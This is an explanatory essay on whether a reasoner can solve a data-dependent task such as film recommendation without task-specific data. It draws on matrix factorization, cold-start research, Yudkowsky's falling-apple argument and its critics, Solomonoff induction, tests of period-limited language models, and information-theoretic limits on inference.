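# Can a reasoning system solve a data-dependent task without task-specific training data?

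## What does it mean to solve a data-dependent task without task-specific data?

A recommender system is a program that ranks items (films, jobs, posts) by how likely a given user is to want them. Most recommenders learn from interaction data, the records of what users clicked, watched, bought or rated. Recommendation is therefore a data-dependent task, meaning that engineers have so far solved it by training a model on many observations of the behavior it has to predict. We can ask in several ways whether a capable enough reasoner could do without those observations, and the answers are not all the same.

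On its opening day, a new film service has a catalogue of a few thousand films, with titles, cast lists and descriptions, but no viewing records from anyone. It must still choose what to show on the home page of someone who has just signed up. Netflix, by contrast, has been refining its recommendation system for twenty years. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

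### How a recommender learns

Film ratings can be stored in a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a rating in each cell where that user has rated that film. Nearly all the cells are empty because each person has seen only a small fraction of the catalogue, and the recommender has to predict the missing ratings. Collaborative filtering predicts them from other users' behaviour, without needing any description of the films. If the people who agree with you about ten films also liked an eleventh, it recommends the eleventh to you.

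Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the version behind their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Matrix factorization gives every film a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers and every user a list of the same length. A film's numbers measure how much it has of certain qualities, and a user's numbers measure the taste for them. Nobody picks the qualities in advance. They come out of the ratings, and while some resemble "comedy versus drama", others have no interpretation that anyone can find. To see how well a user and a film fit, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Call that sum the match. The prediction is then:

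predicted rating = overall average + film's offset + user's offset + match

In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a user named Joe rates everything 0.3 below average. Before accounting for Joe's particular tastes, the estimate of his rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. To include his tastes, suppose films have only two qualities, with invented numbers for each. *Titanic* has 0.5 of the first and 1.0 of the second, and Joe's tastes for them are 0.8 and −0.2. Multiplying each quality by his taste for it and adding the results gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the prediction to 4.1.

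To find the numbers, the program goes through the known ratings one at a time, predicts each, measures the error and shifts the relevant numbers a little in the direction that shrinks it. It also pays a penalty for large numbers, which stops it from reading too much into a handful of ratings. Overall it looks for the numbers that minimise:

(squared errors, summed over the known ratings) + λ × (squares of all the fitted numbers)

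where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the stranger had joined an established service instead. She has rated nothing, so no error term in the formula involves her. Only the penalty affects her numbers, and it is smallest when they are all zero. Her match with every film is therefore zero, and her predictions reduce to the average plus each film's offset. She gets the same list as every other newcomer, with the best-rated films first. For the same reason, a film that nobody has rated is predicted to be exactly average. On the new service, all the numbers are zero and every film ties, so the program runs without errors but its output is useless.

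A recommender faces what engineers call a cold start when it has no interaction data for a new user, a new item or a new service. Netflix asks new users to choose a few titles they like, and those who skip the step get a "diverse and popular set of titles". What users go on to watch soon outweighs these initial choices. A new film service can't fall back on popular titles as easily, because popularity is a count of what people watched. It would have to judge popularity from another source, such as cinema takings.

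The alternative to collaborative filtering is a content-based method, which builds a profile of each film (genre, cast and so on) and each user, then matches them. At the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts built song profiles by scoring hundreds of musical traits. A content-based method can recommend a new film on the day it arrives, but Koren and colleagues judge collaborative filtering generally more accurate because behaviour carries information that is hard to put into a profile. Profiles seem to work poorly for films. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) note that cast and genre have been relatively poor predictors of what people watch, and for their own model of Netflix viewing they inferred films' characteristics from viewers' choices.

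Since 2009, Netflix and others have moved their recommenders to deep neural networks and then to models that process a user's whole viewing history as a sequence. All of these still learn from interaction data.

### Three readings of the question

Task-specific data are observations of the task itself, as opposed to general knowledge about the world. For the film service, they are records of its own users choosing among films. The distinction is slightly blurred. Box-office takings are evidence of what people like to watch, though not about these users or this catalogue. Another service's ratings file is closer to task-specific data, and a reasoner that had memorised one would have seen something very close to the answers.

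The strictest way to take the question is the no-observation reading, in which the reasoner has no data about the world and must deduce the answer. For the film service this means taking away the descriptions as well, because a title or a cast list is already an observation. What remains is a few thousand labels and an instruction to rank them for somebody. The reasoner has no grounds for putting any label above any other, however long it thinks, so it can do no better than shuffle them. (Multiplying two large numbers is different: there the rules of arithmetic settle the result, and the no-observation reading has an easy yes.)

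Most people who ask the question probably have the general-knowledge reading in mind, in which the reasoner knows much about the world but has seen no data from this task. It may have read reviews, plot summaries and decades of arguments about films, and it knows that few adults choose cartoons made for toddlers. From this it can form a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing data from the task. There are two common ways to turn such knowledge into a ranking. One is to describe the user and the films to a language model and ask for a ranked list. The other is to use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, and rank the films by how close their descriptions are to the description of the user.

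Both techniques need some description of the user, and the stranger has supplied none. A reasoner with superb knowledge of cinema could still only design one page for all newcomers, perhaps adjusted for their language, device and time of day. That page might be good, but it would not reflect any one newcomer's taste.

It is therefore worth checking what a given experiment lets the model see. Researchers call a performance zero-shot when the model has had no training on the task and no worked examples of it, but recommendation research uses the term more loosely. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 220 papers, uses "zero-shot" for a new system that has no information from other users but does have the user's own recent history. In the tests in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues,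 2026), a "cold" user has between one and ten past interactions, and the model has already trained on other people's. *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* (Kusano, Abe and Takeoka, 2025) comes closest to the film service. It allows no training at all, and it separates a narrow cold start, where the model sees only a profile such as age and occupation, from a broad one, where it sees a few items the user liked. Those items are task-specific data, so a model that needs even a few of them has not solved the task without such data.

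Under the self-gathered-data reading, the reasoner starts with no task data but may gather its own. It can ask the stranger a question, as Netflix does, or show her a film and see whether she plays it. Zhang, Bei and colleagues describe recommenders that treat a newcomer as an exploration problem, balancing the film she is most likely to enjoy against the film whose reception would reveal most about her. For the film service, the answer under this reading is clearly yes, given time, since every established service once had no data. The interesting question is then how much this burdens her, since each question tries her patience and each exploratory pick replaces a film she would more likely have enjoyed.

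That burden depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh's *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions a definition of intelligence along these lines, based on how much data one must see in a domain before operating competently in it. A recommender can serve the stranger well on her first evening if it needs only five answers from her, but she will quit long before answering five hundred.

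### The method and the fitted answer

A "solution" can mean either the method, which is the program that learns, or the fitted answer. For the film service, the fitted answer is the numbers attached to each film and each user, and ultimately what this particular stranger wants to watch.

An engineer can write the method before the service has any customers. Koren and colleagues' procedure mentions no particular film or person, and it would work just as well for songs. A strong reasoner might well invent a better method without user data, though it would need some data from somewhere to check that the method was better. The fitted numbers, however, depend on the data in the table. If the table is empty, they come out as zeros for that reason, and not because of a bug that a cleverer engineer could fix.

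Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI in general. Learning algorithms transfer well between tasks, but what they learn usually doesn't. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm that produced it can also produce a Go player, as DeepMind's AlphaZero showed. Its makers didn't have to invent a new algorithm for Go, but AlphaZero still had to play a great deal of Go to learn it.

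The modern recommender that Zielnicki and colleagues built stores no numbers for individual users. It computes a person's current tastes from their viewing history, using the same parameters for everyone, so a newcomer with a short history needs no new fitting. Those parameters came from the choices of two million Netflix users, so they are as much a part of the fitted answer as Joe's numbers were, even though the model can seem to have a general skill of reading people. The new service would need to find out both how tastes in films relate to one another and what the stranger herself likes.

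A well-read reasoner could use general knowledge to replace the zeros for both the films and the stranger. It could start each film from what critics and audiences have written about it, and the stranger from what people in general like. These guesses are a sort of fitted answer because they rest on other people's observations, which separates the general-knowledge reading from pure deduction. Only an experiment can establish how good the guesses are.

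### What would count as a working solution

The lowest standard is to beat chance. Kusano and colleagues give the model 50 items for each test user, three that the user later chose and 47 drawn at random from those the user had never interacted with. The score is the share of the three that the model ranks in its top ten. A random ranking scores 0.2 on average, so a ranking that reliably scores higher contains some information, though not necessarily about the user. The films people choose tend to be better known than films drawn at random, so ranking by fame alone should also score above 0.2.

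So a more demanding standard is to beat the list of popular titles. In a simple model, Aridor and colleagues split a film's value to a viewer into its general popularity, which is the same for everyone, and a part specific to that viewer. The popular list captures only the first part, so to beat it a reasoner has to find the people who would rather see something else. Real recommenders also fall back on popular titles when they have little evidence about a viewer. In a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, improvements to the algorithms shifted viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and people watched more overall.

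The highest of the usual standards is to match a system trained on interactions. Zielnicki and colleagues put rough sizes on the steps in between. Using their model of how American subscribers choose among about 7,000 titles, they estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it swapped its current recommender for a simpler one:

| Recommender in place of the current one | Estimated loss of engagement |
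|---|---|
| Random titles | 16% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| Matrix factorization | 4% |

Popularity recovers only four of the 16 points between random titles and the current system. Matrix factorization, which Netflix was using about ten years earlier, recovers twelve. The biggest step, eight points, comes from replacing a common list with a personal one, which requires the service to know something about individual viewers.

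These are estimates from a model, though its predictions of how viewers switch between titles agreed fairly well with a separate randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86). All the authors have worked for Netflix, as employees or as a contractor. The losses look small partly because subscribers can still search for a film or continue a series. On a new service nobody has a series to continue, so a poor home page would probably cause larger losses.

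How hard it is to be "as good as a trained system" also depends on how much data that system was trained on. A reasoning system with broad knowledge might easily beat the film service's own collaborative filter after a week, when the filter would have very little data. The filter would be much harder to beat after ten years and a hundred million viewers. Anyone who claims that reasoning can replace interaction data therefore needs to say how much of it the trained system had.

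This question matters to forecasters because, if reasoning can replace data, progress made inside a data centre carries over quickly to other work. Forethought expects AI systems that do AI research to find a learning algorithm so sample-efficient that gathering the remaining data would take only a few months. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, replies that the relevant data for most tasks do not exist yet, and that greater sample efficiency does not help when there are no data.

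## How much can a reasoner infer about the world from very little evidence?

Forethought and Reed disagree about how far a better learner can make up for missing data. The boldest claim for reasoning, which predates their dispute, comes from Yudkowsky (2008). In the short story *That Alien Message*, he writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple by webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. If such a reasoner could infer that much from three frames, it might also learn far more about the film service's customers from the opening-day catalogue than the service's engineers suppose.

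### The case for the falling apple

In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star a second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The sequence stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. That is about half a megabyte, less than most phone photographs. Scientists notice that the bits form a grid and that neighbouring cells resemble each other. One of their two leading theories is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and it fits small movements of those objects. Scientists have to make major revisions to their equations of motion after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders are rather dim aliens who think far more slowly than humans do. The story uses the humans to represent a superintelligence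 and the aliens to represent us.

The story proves nothing by itself, because its author decides which guesses turn out right, but the argument behind it rests on claims about the real world. Yudkowsky holds that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense", so someone could write its laws down as a fairly short computer program. The mathematics can also exist before physicists need it, as Riemann's curved geometry did before Einstein used it. A single image contains far more bits than a short program, and people waste nearly all of them. Someone who sees an apple drop, for example, mostly registers that it dropped. In Yudkowsky's view, even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently.

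Yudkowsky's example uses three frames because one gives the apple's position, two give its speed, and three give its acceleration, which indicates a force. If the apple is at heights h₁, h₂ and h₃ in equally spaced frames, then h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁ is zero when it moves steadily and nonzero when something pulls on it. Yudkowsky adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass, because the bend reflects a balance between the grass's weight and its stiffness.

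Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. An extra bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly, so 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in about a million. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that the information is bounded, they assume the bound must be near what humans already manage.

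### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to show how high the bound is. This is an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces one's observations. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method runs all the programs and discards those whose output contradicts the observations so far. It then predicts the next observation by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possibility.

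Suppose the observations so far are 01010101. A short program that prints "01" forever fits them. So does a program that prints "01" four times and then only zeros, but it needs extra instructions for the switch, say 20 bits' worth. The simpler program therefore gets about a million times as much weight, and the method predicts that the alternation will continue.

Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs infinite computing power and no computer can work out in general which programs will ever produce an output. It is a standard for how much could be inferred from a body of evidence, and the claim about the apple is that human science falls far short of that standard.

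### Hume's Adam

In section IV of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that reason cannot predict the effects of things without experience. He wrote that Adam, on his first day and with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Somebody who had never seen anything fall would find nothing in a stone let go in mid-air to suggest that it would move down rather than up. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, a hundred different outcomes are conceivable, and Hume asks why we should prefer one that is "no more consistent or conceivable than the rest".

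Solomonoff induction favors hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs. But a universe whose laws take a long program to describe is logically possible, and which hypotheses count as short depends somewhat on the programming language. The preference for simplicity is therefore an assumption about the world, and physicists trust it largely because it has worked in past experience.

Hume and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, since Hume's Adam has seen nothing of how water behaves, while Yudkowsky's reasoner has at least three webcam frames. Yudkowsky also concedes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. They still differ on how much of the world is correlated with a given observation. Hume thought that reason could find no link between the look of water and drowning. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would survey all the simple universes that contain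 both a clear liquid and a creature with lungs, and might find that in most of them the creature cannot breathe the liquid. But it would first have to know about lungs, which Adam could not see either.

### What three frames leave open

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, checked the claim against actual apples in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay grants the reasoner a good deal. It can decode the image file. If the apple turns slightly between frames, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, so the reasoner can work out that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames make constant acceleration very likely. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

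Newton's law of gravity, which is simpler to test than Einstein's, says that all masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, it gives:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

titotal rounds the gravitational force between the two apples to 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the unrounded force. Even in a vacuum, each apple would move toward the other by only about a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom during a one-second fall. The footage shows two apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction, so it is, if anything, evidence against Newton's law of gravitation.

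Millions of such videos would not help much. Averaging removes random noise, but the wind isn't purely random, and two apples side by side may disturb the air in a way that pushes them together. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used 160 kg balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, which titotal points out is not an experiment anyone runs by accident.

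The frames show a downward acceleration, but many things could cause it. The ground might exert a constant force on everything. A force might act on some hidden property of the objects, like electric charge, or objects might accelerate downward unless something stops them. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in the picture.

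A reasoner who took that step would still not know how the attraction depends on distance. Over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, the pull grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. No webcam could measure either. One reader of the essay pointed out that the inverse square fits naturally with three-dimensional space, but that is an argument from elegance and doesn't use anything in the video. Distinguishing Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's is harder still. Astronomers did it with centuries of telescope records of Mercury's orbit and with photographs of starlight during a solar eclipse. The Sun's gravity deflects that light by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

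The essay opens with a trick question about how one might deduce general relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass. Both pictures are computer graphics, generated by code that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently inferred either theory from them would be wrong about the world they came from.

### Listing a hypothesis and having grounds for it

Some of titotal's readers objected that the essay should have considered a reasoner close to Solomonoff induction rather than a clever physics student. They guessed that general relativity would fit into a program of less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. A few images can hold a couple of megabytes, roughly two thousand times as much, so by this count they contain far more information than anyone needs to pick out the theory.

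The count is too generous because the program has to reproduce the frames, so it must describe an apple, a planet, a camera and the way light turns into pixels, as well as the laws of physics. Another reader expected these extra descriptions to be far longer than the laws. A cruder hypothesis, such as "the red patch accelerates down the screen", can leave out much of this detail.

Most of the bits in a picture also have no bearing on which theory is right. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. In Solomonoff's scheme, if we let programs assign probabilities to the data, two theories A and B compare like this:

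log₂ (odds of A against B) = (length of B − length of A) + log₂ (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

The difference in length is a head start for the shorter program, and the last term is what the evidence adds. Suppose the Newtonian program is 1,000 bits shorter. Einstein's theory then starts 1,000 bits behind and can catch up only through frames that it predicts better. But both theories predict the same falling apple, to within far less than a pixel. The ratio of probabilities is one, its logarithm is zero, and the odds stay where the lengths put them however long the camera runs. (Some readers suspected that general relativity is the simpler theory for a mind fluent in curved geometry. It would then start ahead of Newton's, and the frames would still have added nothing.)

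Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between having a hypothesis and having reason to believe it. A Solomonoff reasoner starts with every program on its list of hypotheses, so general relativity is there before it sees any frames. Yudkowsky claims slightly more, that the theory would be "under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would give the right laws a high probability, and remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced them. The apple sentence is plausible as a claim about which hypotheses an enormously powerful mind would think of, but it fails as a claim about what that mind would have reason to believe, because the frames contain almost nothing that favours general relativity over its rivals.

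For the film service too, a reasoner can easily describe every kind of viewer the newcomer might be, from a horror fan to a parent looking for cartoons. To fill her home page, it needs evidence that favours one description over the others, and how much it needs depends on how varied people's tastes are.

### Einstein was ahead of his evidence

The history of general relativity is better evidence for the power of reasoning than the apple is. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes how little reason there was in the data for Einstein to replace Newton's theory, which was working very well when he began in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies alike. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they had named Vulcan.

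Einstein began with the idea that a man falling off a roof would not feel his own weight. He then imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist dropped would hit the floor just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. The webcam cannot rule out titotal's accelerating spaceship, which is equivalent to Einstein's box.

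Einstein completed the equations of general relativity in November 1915, and most of the evidence for them came later. Arthur Eddington observed the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a more striking case. In 1917 Einstein found that his equations did not allow a universe full of matter to stay still, so he added a term to keep it still. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, which indicated that the universe was expanding, as the equations without the extra term had implied.

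So a theorist can get well ahead of the data, but Einstein did have data. He knew Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of electrical experiments, and he knew that every attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether", the medium that was supposed to carry light, had failed. His case fits the general-knowledge reading, and his general knowledge was extraordinarily precise.

Einstein's reasoning also went wrong, and observation helped to correct it. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields and published a different theory. One reason he later doubted that theory was that it failed to account for Mercury's orbit, which the corrected version got right. Even with the right equations, he wrongly guessed in 1917 that the universe was static, and it took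 telescope observations to show that it wasn't.

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly objects to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism." He argues that no mind, however powerful, could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Someone has to do the experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster than life, but researchers then have to check them against real cells at the cells' own pace.

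Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit produced new knowledge without new measurements, so Kelly overstates the point when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new without a collider. But physics may be unusually well suited to this kind of inference. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest that compact laws exist where events at one scale hardly depend on the details of another. A planet's orbit, for example, hardly depends on what its rocks are made of. In much of chemistry and biology the scales don't separate like this, and there may be no simple theory to find. Taste in films looks closer to biology. Koren and colleagues needed dozens of fitted numbers for every film, and nobody has proposed a law that predicts them.

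### Tests with invented worlds and old books

Asking a current language model to come up with general relativity would only test its memory. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) therefore uses invented worlds with different laws. In one, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The hardest, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The model reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world, infers the rules, restates them precisely and then makes numerical predictions about new situations.

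Zhang tested three models that were leading at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together they completed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. That is a respectable result from a dozen sentences, and stronger models may well do better. In Decay World the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to real-world physics. When a run contained an earlier error, the model's own review reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

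A Bayesian would expect something like the slip. The models were trained on thousands of physics books that all give the same laws, so they start with a very strong prior for those laws, which a dozen observations may not overturn. General knowledge helps a reasoner learn quickly when the world resembles what it was trained on, but hinders learning otherwise.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system given everything known up to 1911 could produce general relativity. This test is easier than it sounds because Einstein had published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, so the system would already have the step that Zahavy considers hardest to automate.

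Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which Shalyt and colleagues cite as an attempt at such a test, uses an earlier cut-off. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of pre-1900 text. Hla trained it further on old physics texts and then gave it problems. According to the documentation for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives evidence of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot bodies, or radioactive decay, and must work out why nineteenth-century physics cannot explain it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

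Hla thus chose the decisive observations for the model and directed it to the contradiction, which is more help than Einstein had with gravity. The model also had to do much less than derive relativity or quantum theory. Zahavy makes the same distinction, between noticing that two theories conflict and finding the one that should replace them. Shalyt and colleagues report no case so far in which an AI has made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework.

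In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, talkie (Willison, 2026). Their announcement, *Introducing talkie*, reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then, but it might work for similar tests of later discoveries.

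All these models are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one of their own, TypewriterLM, and compared it with others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
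| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a small modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions' modern wording may account for part of the gap. On a separate common-sense test, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved by about four points when the researchers rewrote the questions in old-fashioned prose. Still, a model that does no better than chance on the harder school questions was unlikely to discover relativity, so its failure doesn't show what a strong reasoner could do with the same texts.

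Later knowledge also gets into the training text. talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to the way libraries date periodicals. Every volume of a journal that began before 1913 may be dated to the journal's first year, even if it was published decades later. In the documentation for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, which is why Hla also trained a stricter version. GPT-1900 also learned to follow instructions by training on answers that a modern language model had written.

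Measured leakage is small. Even by a lenient standard, the historical models could describe fewer than 1% of the events after their cut-offs. But a single stray physics textbook could spoil an Einstein test, so if a model succeeded, people would suspect that the answer was in its training data. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the models that reason best were all trained on text about relativity, and those that weren't are too weak. talkie's makers said in their announcement that they were training a larger model, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but the amount of old text available for training is limited.

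Zahavy expects language models to fail the test even if they are trained on more text. Zahavy grants that a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive his equations, but argues that it could not make the "jump" from experience to those assumptions. Einstein got there by imagining what falling feels like, and a language model has only words. Zahavy calls such models "structurally incapable" of the jump, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one episode in the history of physics and no experiment. Zahavy suggests training AI in simulated worlds instead, where it can act and see what happens.

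Shalyt and colleagues doubt that AI systems lack imagination, since they have already surprised mathematicians with counterexamples to well-known conjectures. In a large enough space of possibilities, they write, new ideas are easy to find. The hard part is judging which one deserves years of work, and physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little to learn it from. The reasoner at the webcam had the same problem, because general relativity was on its list but it had no reason to choose it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and on historical cases such as Hassabis's. If the systems succeed there but still find nothing comparable in our own world, the remaining laws of physics may be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to discover by thinking.

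## What does a recommender need to know that reasoning cannot supply?

A reasoner that can describe every kind of viewer still has to find out which kind a new subscriber is. Suppose two people join the film service on the same evening, in the same city and on the same model of phone. One loves horror and the other can't stand it. The reasoner has the same facts about both, so any procedure it runs on those facts produces the same home page for both, or the same odds of each page if the procedure involves chance. More reasoning may improve the page, but it can't reveal which of the two likes horror.

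*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, gives a simpler example. Somebody tells you that they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No superintelligence could work out the sex of the third from that. If it knew that slightly more boys than girls are born, it might put the chance of a brother at 51%, but it could get no further. Family photos on the speaker's Facebook page might show the third sibling's sex. The author calls the most that anyone could extract from given data the "maximum inference", and here it is very small.

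Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile like a certain film, and the reasoner knows this but can't tell which people they are. Its most accurate option is to predict "likes it" for the whole group, which is right 60% of the time. If it tries to guess the exceptions by predicting "dislikes it" for a random 40% of the group, its accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

A home page can show several films, which makes this limit matter a little less. If 60% of newcomers want a thriller and 40% want a comedy, a page with one of each includes something they all want, and a good reasoner would look for such mixtures. But there are far more than two kinds of taste, and most people would stop scrolling before a page covered them all.

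### Entropy and the data processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a measure for what the reasoner is missing. Entropy is a measure of remaining uncertainty, and it is zero when the answer is already determined. To calculate it in bits, multiply the probability p of each possible answer by log₂(1/p) and add up the results. For the film that 60% of people like:

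entropy = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, so the reasoner is nearly as uncertain about this person as about a coin. Entropy is also the minimum average number of bits needed to record each answer. The service would need about 970,000 bits to store the answers of a million such people, even with the best possible compression.

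Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose half of the newcomers are students, and 60% of the students like the film, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 40% like it, so without the profiles the reasoner faces 0.97 bits of uncertainty per person. With them, it faces 0.97 bits for each student and 0.72 for each of the others, or 0.85 on average. The profile therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.12 bits, which is called the mutual information between the profile and the verdict. Even this small reduction raises the best possible accuracy from 60% to 70%.

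The data processing inequality limits what thinking can add to this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it for a quantity of interest W, data X that carry some information about W, and anything Y that one computes from X:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I stands for mutual information. For the film service, W is what the newcomer wants, X is everything the reasoner has to go on, and Y is its conclusion. The reasoner makes Y out of X, perhaps with some coin flips, so whatever Y reveals about W was already in X. If all it knows about people is whether they are students, then no argument it builds on that fact, however long, can carry more than 0.12 bits about whether they like the film.

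X includes general knowledge as well as the profile. The 60% figure is general knowledge, and a reasoner that had never read about students and films wouldn't have it. The inequality therefore doesn't limit what a reasoner can gain by reading more.

### How much of a ratings table is about the users

A recommender has to know things about films and things about people, and it's worth counting how much of each. Take a service with 1,000,000 users and 10,000 films, and suppose that 20 hidden taste factors account for every rating, as in matrix factorization. The full table has 10 billion cells. To fill it in, though, one needs only 20 numbers for each user and 20 for each film, or 20,200,000 in all. Some of these are redundant. If one doubles every film's first number and halves every user's, for example, no rating changes. There are 20 × 20 = 400 independent adjustments of this sort, so for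 m users, n films and r factors the count is:

free numbers = r × (m + n − r) = 20 × (1,000,000 + 10,000 − 20) = 20,199,600

The table thus has about 500 times as many cells as free numbers. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, use this kind of count to explain why it may be possible to fill in a nearly empty table.

If the reasoner knew exactly how much each film has of every quality that matters to anybody, that would fix 199,600 of the free numbers, or 1%. The other 20 million describe the users, 20 for each user, and can't be determined from the films.

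That 1% is especially valuable because every user shares it. Joe, in the earlier example, had tastes of 0.8 and −0.2 for two qualities, and *Titanic* had 0.5 of the first and 1.0 of the second. Suppose the service knows the films' numbers but not Joe's. He rates a film that has 1.0 of the first quality and none of the second, and after subtracting the averages the program finds a match of 0.8, so his taste for the first quality must be 0.8. He then rates *Titanic*, with a match of 0.2. The first quality contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that match, so his taste for the second must be −0.2. The program now has both of Joe's numbers from two ratings and can predict his rating of every other film.

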